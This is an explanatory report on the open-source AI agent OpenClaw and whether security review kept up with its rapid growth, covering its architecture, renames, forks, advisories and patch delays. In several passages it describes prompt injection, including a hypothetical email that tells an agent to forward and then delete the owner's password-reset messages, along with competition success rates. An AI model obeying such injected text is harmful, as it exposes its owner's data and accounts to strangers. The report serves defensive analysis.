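# Viral open-source AI agent projects and the limits of security review

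## What are these projects, and what does security review do?

An AI agent is software in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Many agents are open source, so anyone may read, copy and change their code. A few have grown from one person's side project to worldwide use in weeks. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) names AutoGPT, from March 2023, as the first agent to go viral. The best-documented case is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. By March 2026 it had more stars (public bookmarks) than any other software project on GitHub, the site that hosts its code.

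Security review is the set of checks people use to find and fix flaws in software, preferably before attackers exploit them. The question is whether those checks can keep up with a fast-growing project, and what happens to its users if they can't.

### One task and the parts that carry it out

Suppose an owner messages the agent from a phone, asking it to go through the morning's email, answer the routine messages and save the invoices to a folder. The language model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move a file. The program around it, called the *harness*, carries out these actions. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and notes from earlier sessions. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, for instance to fetch the unread messages, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the task is done. OpenClaw is a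 harness. It comes without a model, so the owner connects it to Claude, GPT, Llama or a model running locally.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the route in more detail. An adapter for the chat service receives the owner's message and checks the sender against a list of permitted people. A central process, the gateway, queues the message for the component that runs the model. When the model requests a command, the gateway passes it to a process on the owner's machine. If the owner has set up a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach, the command runs inside it. Otherwise, it has full access to the machine's files.

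Li and colleagues reserve the term "autonomous agent" for software in which a language model keeps a memory across sessions, plans several steps towards a goal, uses outside tools, and acts without a person approving each step. Chatbots and ordinary automation scripts share some of these features. The missing approval matters most for security, because nobody is watching when the agent opens a stranger's email.

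An owner who wants the invoices entered into a particular accounting program can install a *skill*, an add-on made up mostly of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Users install skills from a *registry*, a public catalogue of packages, extensions or skills; OpenClaw's is ClawHub. When a session starts, the harness copies the skill's instruction file into the text the model works from and, according to Suwansathit and colleagues, treats that file as a trusted source of instructions. Installing a skill therefore lets its author write some of the agent's instructions.

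Strangers also contribute changes to the harness itself. Someone who wants the agent to work in Microsoft Teams can write the code and submit it as a *pull request*, a proposed change that a *maintainer* may accept or refuse. Maintainers also have the authority to publish releases. Anyone who doesn't want to wait for an answer can make a *fork*, their own copy of the code to change separately. Making a fork is also the usual first step in preparing a pull request on GitHub, so most forks never become separate products.

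### Why an ordinary bug costs more in an agent

The email agent holds its owner's credentials (passwords and access tokens) and can run commands. It also regularly reads text from strangers. The risk comes from this combination, since either would be manageable alone.

A common mistake is for a program to identify people by a detail that they can change themselves. In a plain chat program, the worst result may be a message under a false name. Suwansathit and colleagues found this mistake repeatedly in OpenClaw's chat adapters, where the sender check determines who may give the agent orders. The project's maintainers write in OpenClaw's *Security trust model* that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority that the owner gave it. A stranger who gets past the sender check can therefore do roughly what the owner can do.

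*Prompt injection* is text planted in material an agent reads that the agent then treats as instructions. It can work even when the harness's code has no mistakes. A stranger might email the agent and ask it to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the weakness lies in how language models work. In SQL injection, an older attack, a web form passes an attacker's text to a database as a command. Programmers learned to stop it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives the owner's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Training and labelling can make a model less likely to obey the email, but David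 C doubts that the weakness will ever be fully fixed.

The danger depends on what else the agent can do. Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The email agent has all three. Switching off its ability to send mail would not help much, since an agent that can run commands can usually reach the internet by other means. Willison's test covers only data theft. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* uses a broader test, in which the attacker needs both a source (a way to influence the agent) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context). This test also covers an email that leads the agent to delete files.

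*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models resist better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In all 129 browser scenarios, they failed against Opus 5.

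That is real progress, but OpenClaw's users get only part of the benefit. Each owner picks the model, which may be an older or cheaper one, and the browser result comes from Anthropic's own software. An attacker can also email many agents at almost no cost, so an attack that succeeds once in several hundred attempts may still be profitable. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) reported that the company had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique on any significant scale. Eleven months later, Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails that target both the human reader and their AI assistant.

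David C advises limiting what the agent can do rather than relying on the model to detect the trick. An agent that reads mail from strangers should have no powers that its owner wouldn't give those strangers. OpenClaw's maintainers accept the premise and tell users to assume that attackers can manipulate the model. Yet by default OpenClaw runs commands on its owner's machine without asking first, which the maintainers defend as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. They say in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* that tighter restrictions brought complaints from users, while looser ones risked security incidents.

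### The stages of review and who does them

Security review follows a rough order, from the first design of a program until a user installs a fix. The table shows who usually does what at each stage, though companies and projects vary a good deal.

| Stage | What happens | In a company | In a volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | People work out what the software can reach and who might abuse it | Security engineers, with the product team | The founder, if anyone |
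| Code review | Someone other than the author reads a proposed change | A colleague, whose approval is often compulsory | A maintainer with time to spare |
| Testing | People run automated tests and stage attacks | Test engineers and paid attack teams | Contributors, plus any outside researchers who take an interest |
| Private report | A finder tells the developers about a flaw | Staff who watch an inbox, often with money for rewards | A maintainer who reads the project's email |
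| Triage | Someone sorts reports into real, duplicate and invalid, and ranks the real ones | A product security team | The same maintainer |
| Fix | Someone writes and checks a repair, in private | Engineers whose managers assign them to it | A maintainer, or the finder |
| Advisory | The developers publish a record of the flaw, the affected versions and the fix | The security team | A maintainer |
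| Installation | Users move to the repaired version | The company, for anything on its own servers; otherwise users, often through automatic updates | Each user, and each project that copied the code |

The stages from private report to advisory follow a practice called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports a flaw privately so that the developers can fix it before it becomes public. GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022) explains that publishing a flaw before a patch exists could expose users to attack. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* adds the step of notifying those *downstream*, whose products, packages and forks depend on or copy the code.

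A company can pay people to cover every row of the table. OpenAI reports that, against prompt injection alone, internal and external teams have spent thousands of hours staging attacks. It also says it uses automated monitors that it can update quickly and pays outsiders who find such flaws. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so many fixes reach users without any action from them. A person who runs OpenClaw on a laptop has to install a new version to get a fix.

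In a volunteer project, the same few maintainers do nearly every job, and they handle vulnerability reports while also keeping the project running. Many projects never prepare for the first report. Google's *A new resource for coordinated vulnerability disclosure in open source projects* (2021) attributes this partly to contributors' lack of time. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists a lot to prepare, including a written security policy, a team to manage vulnerabilities, a channel for reports, a private place to develop patches, a contact for obtaining a CVE (an entry in the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities), a list of parties to warn early, and a runbook for the response. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* describes free tools for some of this, such as private reporting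 and draft advisories, but someone still has to find time to read the report.

OpenClaw now has an address for reporting security flaws and asks people who find them not to post publicly before a fix. Its design review came late. Its threat model (OpenClaw, 2026), which describes who might attack the software and how, was still a "1.0-draft" on 4 February 2026, six days after the project took its present name and began its steepest growth.

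Triage also depends on a project's *trust model*, which states whom the project trusts with what, and therefore what counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers close reports that show only prompt injection, unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login check or a sandbox. This rule is defensible because no patch to the harness can make a model immune, and a few maintainers cannot investigate every email that tricks one. But it also means that an owner can lose data to an attack that the project will never list as a vulnerability.

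Skills can skip the early stages entirely. A skill goes from its author to the user through the registry, and no harness maintainer has to read it unless the registry's rules require it. Li and colleagues found that ClawHub had no such requirement in the first weeks after the rename.

### What it means to outrun review

A project has *outrun* its security review when its users, code or add-ons grow faster than the people and tools that check them, and the gap causes harm or leaves known flaws unfixed. One can measure the gap by comparing the number of pull requests, vulnerability reports or new skills that arrive in a week with the number reviewers get through. One can measure the consequences by how long flaws stay open after a report, how many users still run a vulnerable version, and which thefts trace back to a known flaw or an unchecked skill. OpenClaw's maintainers use AI to review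 code, so counting only human reviewers would exaggerate the gap.

A long queue does not meet the definition by itself. Ten thousand unread pull requests put users at risk only if maintainers accept them unchecked. Users are also at risk when the queue consists of reports about flaws in software they are already running.

Saying that a project has many bugs is a weaker claim, though the two are easy to confuse. The number of known bugs depends heavily on how many people look for them. OpenSSF has described security researchers turning their attention to open-source code and finding flaws that had gone unnoticed, with some friction between them and the maintainers. A famous project attracts more of these researchers than an obscure one, so a long list of advisories may mean that review is working.

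Some of the evidence against OpenClaw supports only the weaker claim. Li and colleagues write that development outpaced the project's ability to set up security governance, citing nine new entries in a public vulnerability tracker over four days in March 2026. A productive week of bug-hunting would also explain that increase. Their observation that the project had no security response team in January and February is stronger evidence, because it concerns the project's capacity for review. Suwansathit and colleagues come closer to showing the second half of the definition. They report that a new wave of advisories arrived in late February while the maintainers were still merging patches for the previous one. This suggests that the team was under strain, but it doesn't show how long any single flaw stayed open or whether anyone was harmed. They also write that the disclosure process matured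 in March and April, so a project may grow faster than its security review can handle for a time and then catch up.

A hobbyist project is one that a person or small group starts in their own time, without a company's budget or security staff, and maintains mainly through unpaid work. The term doesn't imply that the developers lack skill. Steinberger, for example, had earlier founded PSPDFKit, a company that makes software for handling PDF files.

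By this definition OpenClaw was a hobbyist project until about the end of January 2026, while Steinberger was its sole maintainer. OpenAI hired him in February, and plans for a foundation to look after the project followed. The maintainers GitHub interviewed about six months after the first release included two foundation staff members and a principal software engineer at Red Hat, a large open-source company. One person working on a side project missed a flaw in December 2025, and a team that included professional engineers missed another the following summer.

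## How did OpenClaw spread, change names and get copied?

Agents first spread like this in the spring of 2023. AutoGPT, which appeared that March, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and ran the model in the same kind of loop that OpenClaw uses. Within days, the investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a short script that kept a to-do list. The model did the top task, added new ones and reordered the list. Both projects quickly gained GitHub stars, but users had to work at a command line and pay for every call to the model, and the agents often repeated steps without finishing anything. The projects appealed mostly to curious programmers.

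OpenClaw gave its agent more access and reached people who don't program. Li and colleagues credit its combination of familiar chat apps, full access to the owner's computer and an open marketplace for add-ons. Of the eight agent frameworks they compared, only OpenClaw both ran as a single program on its owner's machine and took add-ons from such a marketplace. Newcomers on the project's Discord chat server asked Steinberger what a terminal was. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he recalls telling them not to use the software if they had to ask, but they installed it anyway.

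### From weekend project to 388,000 stars

The first commit (a saved change to the code) dates from 25 November 2025, according to Willison (2026). The project began as Warelay, a link between WhatsApp and a language model, and soon became Clawdbot. It drew modest interest for about two months, then quickly became popular in late January.

| Date in 2026 | Stars | Other counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
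| 30 January | over 114,000 | | Willison |
| Mid-February | 196,000 | 10,000 commits, 600 contributors | Willison |
| 3 March | 250,829 | | Li and colleagues |
| 24 March | 335,000 | | Li and colleagues |
| Late April | over 360,000 | over 1,800 contributors | Li and colleagues |
| 26 August | about 388,000 | over 80,000 commits, 81,000 forks | GitHub |

The project took off under its earlier names, before it became OpenClaw at the end of January. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reported 114,000 stars within a day of that change, so Li and colleagues are too late in dating the take-off to the day of the renaming. Many early users therefore found and installed the program under a name it was about to drop.

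A second wave came from China in March, when traffic from Chinese internet addresses rose by 1,436% in a month. New stars slowed after that, with only about 28,000 added between late April and late August. But contributors kept changing the code, making about 70,000 commits between mid-February and late August, most of them after the rush of new stars had passed.

GitHub stars don't show how many people use OpenClaw, because anyone with an account can star a project without installing it, and someone who installs it from a tutorial may never visit GitHub. Other measures come closer, but they disagree. Li and colleagues cite more than 3 million monthly users in late April. They also cite scans from late March that found about 500,000 installations reachable from the open internet, a count that excludes every installation on a properly closed network. In the summer, OpenClaw's new foundation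 announced that 4.5 million new "claws" were appearing every week. The foundation doesn't define a claw, and one owner can create many, so this figure doesn't show how many people are at risk.

### Three names in four days

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the name Clawdbot. Steinberger says one of its employees sent him a friendly email asking for a quick change, and he asked for two days. He needed matching names on X, GitHub and npm (the registry for JavaScript packages), as well as web domains. After he learned from another email that the lawyers were getting uneasy, he settled on Moltbot because he had the domains for it.

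OpenClaw's project lore page dates this decision to the early morning of 27 January 2026, and 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* gives the same day. Steinberger never liked the new name. The lore page puts the change to OpenClaw at 4 a.m. GMT on 30 January, which was still the evening of 29 January in the Americas. That probably explains why Li and colleagues give the earlier date. Steinberger's announcement on the OpenClaw site is undated, but a blog post, *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (2026), quoted it on 30 January.

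During the first rename, Steinberger had two browser windows open on X, one to rename the project's account to Moltbot and the other to give the old handle to an empty account so that nobody else could take it. Somebody took the handle while he was moving the mouse between windows. Steinberger says this took five seconds, though it is often retold as ten. The stolen account was soon promoting cryptocurrency tokens and spreading malware.

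He then renamed his personal GitHub account by mistake. By the time he noticed, about 30 seconds later, someone had registered his old username and begun serving malware from it. On npm, he had reserved an account but not the main package name, which someone else registered during the minute his upload took. Friends at GitHub and X helped him recover the accounts, which took a few hours on GitHub and about a day on X.

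Malwarebytes' *Clawdbot's rename to Moltbot sparks impersonation campaign* reports that the project's GitHub organisation, the account that holds the code, also briefly lost its name. But Steinberger wrote, in a post that MEXC quotes, that the mistake affected only his personal account. He made the change himself, so his version is the better evidence. It is also less alarming, because it means people who went to the project's own page still got the real code.

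Even before any of this, token promoters had been spamming Steinberger's Discord server about every half hour and pressing him to claim fees from tokens he had nothing to do with. The stolen accounts let them appear to speak for the project. By the afternoon of 27 January, *ClawdBot Creator Disowns Crypto After Scammers Hijack AI Project Rebrand* (Okoth, 2026) had reported that Steinberger disowned the tokens.

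cryptonewz's *Fake 'ClawdBot' AI Token Hits $16M Before 90% Crash* reports that a token called $CLAWD reached an early peak market capitalisation of $16 million, then fell from roughly $8 million to under $800,000 when Steinberger denied any link to it. Market capitalisation is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. A few small trades can set the price of a new token, and the holders could never all have sold at the peak. Buyers did lose money, but the often-repeated $16 million figure doesn't measure what they paid or what the promoters took.

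Steinberger ran the second rename in secret. He and a few contributors listed every name they would have to register, invented decoys and watched X for leaks. He paid $10,000 for a business account on X to claim the unused @openclaw handle. A coding agent spent about ten hours changing the name throughout the code. The team then moved the GitHub, X and npm accounts and the documentation in three hours. Even so, somebody put up a copy of the website that served malware, and a new token appeared within minutes.

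Steinberger spent about ten hours planning how to keep the change secret, on top of the days he had already spent looking for names. Security researchers were flooding him with email that week, and he was still doing most of the project's work himself.

### What a new name does to security

npm has no way to rename a package, so the developer has to publish the program again under the new name. The old package stays in the registry unless someone removes it. A person following a January tutorial could still install clawdbot and get the last version published there, with whatever flaws it contained. Steinberger did plan for existing users. After the first rename he told them that the next update would work as before.

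People also keep following links to names that a project has given up. Steinberger found that X didn't forward visitors from his old handle, so articles that linked to it sent readers to the person who had stolen it. GitHub forwards old project addresses, but only until somebody registers the old name and creates a project with the same title. Steinberger says he had to hand the old web domains to Anthropic and could not redirect visitors to the new site. He feared that people who reached a dead page would search for the program and land on a malicious copy. Malwarebytes found fake domains that imitated Moltbot's landing page. A temporary notice at the old address would have protected these visitors, though Anthropic would have had to tolerate the disputed name a little longer.

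Name changes can also cause scanners to miss warnings about flaws, because many scanners compare the names and versions of installed packages with a list of advisories. *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026), an automated index, gives six search terms for finding all of the project's records: openclaw, clawdbot, moltbot, clawhub and two npm identifiers. CVE-2026-24763, a flaw in the project's Docker sandbox, appears under the product name clawdbot. The record for CVE-2026-25253 names OpenClaw but points to the old npm package.

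Those two records do little harm by themselves. Version 2026.1.29 fixed both flaws around the time of the final rename, so people who installed the program as OpenClaw should already have the fixes. People still running the old package are at greater risk, because a scanner that looks for clawdbot may miss flaws recorded only under OpenClaw. One example is CVE-2026-28466, a critical flaw in versions before 2026.2.14 that lets an attacker with valid credentials run commands without the owner's approval.

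The rename also introduced an error into the project's own history. The lore page now reads "OpenClaw won" the vote on 27 January, three days before the project adopted that name. An earlier copy on Moltbot's documentation site has "Moltbot won". A search-and-replace across all the documentation probably caused the change. The error is harmless on a humorous page about lobsters, but the same kind of error would mislead someone trying to date a vulnerability.

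Some of these problems were specific to OpenClaw. AutoGPT still has essentially the same name it had in 2023, so its users never had to work out which package or account was the real one. Others come with any popular project. Token promoters had pestered Steinberger over his earlier software, though less persistently. AutoGPT also receives contributions from AI agents, and GitHub features its maintainer, Nicholas Tindle, discussing the instructions and limits he uses to control them.

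### Forks, rewrites and company products

Four alternatives called NanoClaw, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and Nanobot had appeared by 12 February. People were copying OpenClaw partly to fix it. Li and colleagues eventually classified more than 50 derivatives and found that their developers mostly changed how the agent runs, where it runs and how well it is protected.

In February, the owner of ai.com advertised an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" around the Super Bowl. Willison found that visitors could only reserve a username, and thought the product looked like vaporware.

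Large companies also built on the code. NVIDIA's NemoClaw uses one command to install OpenClaw with NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and OpenShell, a runtime meant to make the agent safer. Microsoft Scout offers always-on agents for office work, each with its own identity and subject to company controls. The foundation describes Scout as "powered by OpenClaw open-source technology" and says that Microsoft contributes changes back to the project.

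How a fix reaches each copy depends on how that copy uses OpenClaw's code. If the maintainers repair the check on who may give the agent orders, people who run the official version get the repair by updating. NemoClaw installs OpenClaw itself, so its users can get the repair in much the same way, as long as NVIDIA's installer installs the new version. Scout's users depend on Microsoft to add the repair to Scout.

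A fork's owner has more to do, because GitHub doesn't push changes into forks. The owner has to notice the fix and merge it, reconciling the two versions if both sides have edited the same file. Merging the whole new release also brings in every other change, including some the owner may have forked the project to avoid. The owner can instead copy only the fix, but has to find it first.

The commit that fixes an OpenClaw vulnerability can be hard for fork maintainers to find. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected all 602 advisories that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026 and tried to match each one to its fixing commit. It failed for 130 of them (more than a fifth). Matching the rest required a second database, because GitHub's advisory interface doesn't supply the fixing commit. A maintainer could probably find some of the missing fixes by reading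 the project's history, but OpenClaw was publishing almost six advisories a day, too many for someone who maintains a small fork in their spare time to keep up with.

OpenClaw is written in TypeScript, ZeroClaw in Rust and PicoClaw in Go, so OpenClaw's patches can't be applied directly to the rewrites. The rewrites avoid many of OpenClaw's coding errors but may repeat its design mistakes, and their developers have to work out for themselves whether each OpenClaw advisory applies.

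A new name is no evidence that a product is safer. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attacks succeeded against a variant called QClaw. Those attacks may have exploited weaknesses that QClaw inherited from OpenClaw or ones that its own developers introduced, so the total doesn't show whether copying the code made security worse.

Large partners also hear about flaws through better channels. Tencent's internal security team and the project share vulnerabilities directly, and Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security and other work. The owner of a small fork usually learns about a flaw from the public advisory, when attackers can read it too. The foundation presents its partners as evidence that companies give back to the project, but Steinberger told GitHub that companies don't contribute back by default, and described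 many as just maintaining a fork "and not caring".

### One fix on its way downstream

OpenClaw's maintainers fixed CVE-2026-59261 in version 2026.5.28, which, judging by the project's date-based version numbers, came out around 28 May 2026. In earlier versions, a settings file in the agent's working folder could override the credentials that OpenClaw used for its model provider. An attacker who could plant such a file, perhaps in a shared project, could use it to expose private data.

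Some people install OpenClaw through Nixpkgs, the package collection for the Linux distribution NixOS. Volunteers maintain the recipes that build each program. Nixpkgs has an unstable branch, which receives new versions continually, and a stable branch, which changes much less between its twice-yearly releases. A fix may reach the unstable branch in an ordinary update, but somebody usually has to *backport* it, or add it separately, to the stable branch.

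The Nixpkgs security tracker turns incoming CVE records into suggestions, which a volunteer accepts or dismisses. Around July, a volunteer accepted the record for CVE-2026-59261 with a note that the stable version still "needs some upgrades". The fix had existed for a month or more by then, but users on the more cautious stable branch still didn't have it. Some of that delay may not be the volunteers' fault, since the tracker can't create a suggestion until someone publishes the CVE. This wasn't the only case. Another of the tracker's records, *NIXPKGS-2026-2237* (2026), groups flaws in versions before 2026.5.26 under a title that includes "backport needed".

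The Nixpkgs security tracker lists three maintainers for the OpenClaw package, and a search for the package returns 497 records. One record describes a flaw in how OpenClaw applied channel rules to Discord buttons. Almost five months after the record was created, nobody had triaged it, although OpenClaw had fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.28. Users may have had the fix anyway, because a newer package includes it regardless of triage, but they would not have learned this from the tracker.

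Other Linux distributions can move faster. Snyk's *GHSA-9f72-qcpw-2hxc Affecting openclaw package* (2026) listed a flaw in the OpenClaw package for MinimOS on 5 March and recommended upgrading to version 2026.2.25, which was then about a week old. The entry had no CVE number, so a tracker that starts from CVE records, like the one for Nixpkgs, could have missed it.

By the time the package reached version 2026.3.12, the Nixpkgs volunteers had also marked OpenClaw as having known vulnerabilities. Nix, the program that installs the packages, won't install anything with that mark unless the user overrides the block. The mark warns people who never read advisories, but it doesn't fix the vulnerabilities. It also stopped the package's update script from fetching new versions, so Masum Reza merged a change that made the script override the warning.

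## How fast does the code change, and how much can be reviewed?

In May 2026, OpenClaw took in more than 500 commits a day. The volunteers who package it for Nix were trying to follow those changes, and OpenClaw's own maintainers faced the same volume while they could still refuse a bad change. How much the maintainers could have read is largely a matter of arithmetic. It is less clear whether the pace has anything to do with OpenClaw's start as a side project.

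### Company projects move fast too

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-source harnesses for agents that write and repair software, between March 2025 and February 2026. Google, OpenAI and Alibaba each make one, and two smaller companies, Anomaly and OpenHands, make the others. For comparison, the paper included two conventional tools, Microsoft's code editor VS Code and GitHub's command-line program.

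| Project | Releases a week | Commits a day | Commits per release | Median review time | Issues closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode (Anomaly) | 18.0 | 34.2 | 13 | 3 hours | 54% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 12.4 | 13.0 | 7 | 3 hours | 78% |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.3 | 21.0 | 14 | 4 hours | 82% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 10.0 | 19.9 | 14 | 18 hours | 57% |
| OpenHands CLI (OpenHands) | 1.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 4 hours | 69% |
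| VS Code (Microsoft) | 0.8 | 47.9 | 421 | 43 minutes | 89% |
| GitHub CLI (GitHub) | 0.6 | 4.8 | 52 | 39 hours | 82% |

The harnesses published between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, while the conventional projects published fewer than one. Commit rates differed much less, and VS Code had the highest. Each VS Code release contained about 421 commits, compared with 7 to 14 for the harnesses, so there was more time to find faults in a typical VS Code change before it reached most users.

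The release counts also exaggerate the difference from VS Code. Qwen Code's 288 releases include nightly builds and other previews. When Ben Sghaier and colleagues excluded those for a later experiment, a little over 40 ordinary releases remained, or roughly 1.5 a week. That is about twice VS Code's rate, compared with twelve times when previews are included. The counts for the other harnesses may include previews too.

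Quick review isn't unique to the harnesses either, since VS Code had the shortest median time in the table. These elapsed times don't show how carefully anyone read the code. Ben Sghaier and colleagues suspect that AI reviewers account for some of the speed at the harness projects. VS Code's advantage is its staff, with 68 active contributors in an average month. They closed 89% of their issues (bug reports and requests), while OpenCode's team closed 54% of a far smaller number.

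So speed is not a hobbyist trait. Large companies release agent software just as quickly, but they can pay people to read it.

It is also unclear how much users gain from the speed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues connected 35 successive releases of Qwen Code to the same copy of a language model, so only the harness changed. Each release made two attempts at each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. A task counted as solved if the agent's repair passed all the tests.

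The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with no significant improvement over time. The rank correlation between release order and the share solved was 0.21, where 1 would mean that every release beat the one before it. A correlation at least that strong would occur about 23% of the time if there were no trend. One of the earliest releases had the highest score, 39%. The agent's use of tokens, the fragments of text that model providers charge for, rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones.

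A test of fifty tasks could miss a modest gain, and a newer model might make better use of newer features. Releases that consisted mainly of new features did tend to score higher. The experiment also measured only bug fixing, so Qwen Code may have become safer or more pleasant to use. Still, someone who had stayed on a release from a few months earlier would have lost little on these tasks, which weakens one objection to slowing down.

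### How many reviewers would OpenClaw have needed?

Commits to OpenClaw's main code repository rose from 2,151 in December 2025 to 16,832 in May 2026, then fell to 7,124 in June, according to *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026). In December, when Steinberger was the only maintainer, the project averaged 69 commits a day, compared with 48 for VS Code. It averaged 543 a day in May, and in June it still had about five times as many commits as VS Code.

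Pull requests peaked two months before commits. In March, contributors opened 16,859 pull requests, nearly a third of all those Xiong and Zhang could retrieve, and people filed 11,211 issues. Commits may have peaked later because maintainers were working through the spring's backlog, but maintainers also write a lot of code themselves, and the monthly totals don't separate that code from work on the backlog.

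A backlog grows whenever pull requests arrive faster than maintainers deal with them:

*backlog at the end = backlog at the start + (arrivals per day − reviews per day) × days*

March's total averages about 544 pull requests a day. If maintainers had dealt with 400 a day, the queue would have grown by 144 a day, or nearly 4,500 over the month. A weekend of extra effort would clear a few hundred, but the queue would then grow at the same rate as before.

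The number of people needed to stop the growth depends on how long each pull request takes:

| Time per pull request | Hours of review a day | People reviewing for eight hours, seven days a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 45 | 6 |
| 15 minutes | 136 | 17 |
| 1 hour | 544 | 68 |

If reviewers take weekends off, the work needs 24 people instead of 17. They would have no time to write code, answer issues or read vulnerability reports. Five minutes is enough to reject a duplicate or approve a spelling correction, but checking that a new chat adapter identifies its senders properly could easily take an hour, and flaws of that kind kept getting into OpenClaw.

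These figures overstate the review load in one respect, because maintainers can close a pull request after a glance or limit who may open one. The number they merge matters more for security. According to the release notes, OpenClaw *v2026.9.1* contained 1,186 pull requests from 281 contributors, plus 28 direct commits. Reviewing the pull requests at 15 minutes each would take almost 300 hours. Any review of the direct commits had to happen outside the pull request process.

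The previous release, version 2.0, was even larger. Bangkila, in *OpenClaw 2.0*, puts the work behind it at 16,000 pull requests over seven weeks, or about 330 a day. Ten people reviewing code full time, with no days off, could have spent about 15 minutes on each.

### What automated review changes

An AI reviewer can read 544 pull requests in a day if someone pays for the tokens. If it could settle four out of five by itself, people would have about 109 left, or 27 hours of work at 15 minutes each, which four reviewers could manage. But the tool would be deciding about 435 cases a day alone. If it were wrong in 1% of them, it would make about four mistakes a day, and the maintainers wouldn't know which four. Closing a useful pull request by mistake does little harm, but merging a dangerous one could expose every user who updates.

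Ordinary automated tests can miss changes that make an agent worse. Every change to Qwen Code that Ben Sghaier and colleagues linked to a loss of quality had passed the project's automated checks. For example, version 0.1.5, released one day after version 0.1.4, solved the same share of tasks but used 52% more tokens, because developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presented results to the model. The new code worked as the tests required, but no test checked how the model would behave when using it.

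Those checks were not AI reviewers, and the harm was a higher bill for the user, but a security problem could get through in the same way. If a contributor reworded the agent's instructions and made it slightly more likely to obey a stranger's email, every test of the code could still pass. Catching that requires running the agent against staged attacks before and after the change, which costs far more than running a normal test suite.

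However good the tools become, people still have to decide whether a feature should exist and whether it is worth letting a new group of people give the agent orders. Under OpenClaw's *Release policy*, machines test each stable release on Linux, Windows and macOS, but the person leading the release must decide whether a failure is real or random. They may rerun a test that failed at random at most twice, and the release can't go out if a selected job still fails.

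The same policy also favours speed in places. Warnings about flaws in third-party packages that OpenClaw depends on never delay a release. The maintainers record each warning and ship the repair later, although known malware does stop publication. There is a case for this, since many such flaws can't be exploited through the program that includes the package, and waiting would delay OpenClaw's own fixes. However, users may install a version that the maintainers already know contains a vulnerable package.

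### Do fast fixes reach users?

"Release early, release often" is an old open-source motto. Frequent releases bring problems to light sooner, and a team that can release at any time can publish a security fix as soon as it is ready. OpenClaw has fixed security flaws quickly. Admin By Request, a security vendor, reports that the maintainers patched a flaw that let a malicious web page take over the agent less than 24 hours after it was first reported, in version 2026.1.29. They fixed a related flaw equally fast in February. The security newsletter tl;dr sec found the speed heartening and estimated that it had probably made tens to hundreds of thousands of people safer. OpenClaw's maintainers argue that critics should count fixes as well as disclosures.

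Faster fixes only help users who install them. After a vulnerability is reported, a user stays exposed until the developers publish a fix and the user installs it. If a project cuts the time to publish a fix from 30 days to one, users who install it a week later are exposed for 8 days instead of 37.

For *Beyond the Hype*, SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security, scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels and read the product name in each page's title. Of 23,505 panels, 39.5% still had the name Clawdbot, 38.5% had Moltbot, and only 22% had OpenClaw, a name introduced at about the same time as version 2026.1.29. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) covered the scan on 9 February, so about 78% of the panels were probably running vulnerable versions up to eleven days after the fix.

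That is slow, but not unusually so. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) cites an earlier study of flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which found that more than two thirds of the affected servers were still vulnerable two weeks after the flaws were disclosed in 2002. OpenClaw's figure also comes from an unrepresentative group. People who leave a control panel open to the whole internet have already neglected one precaution, and other owners may update sooner.

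In February, SecurityScorecard had found 28,663 addresses with exposed panels and flagged 12,812 installations as open to takeover. (SiliconANGLE also quotes a share of 63%, which doesn't fit these counts.) SecurityScorecard's updated page gives about 42,900 addresses and about 15,200 vulnerable installations. The number of vulnerable installations therefore rose, but their share fell from about 45% to 35% because newcomers were running recent versions.

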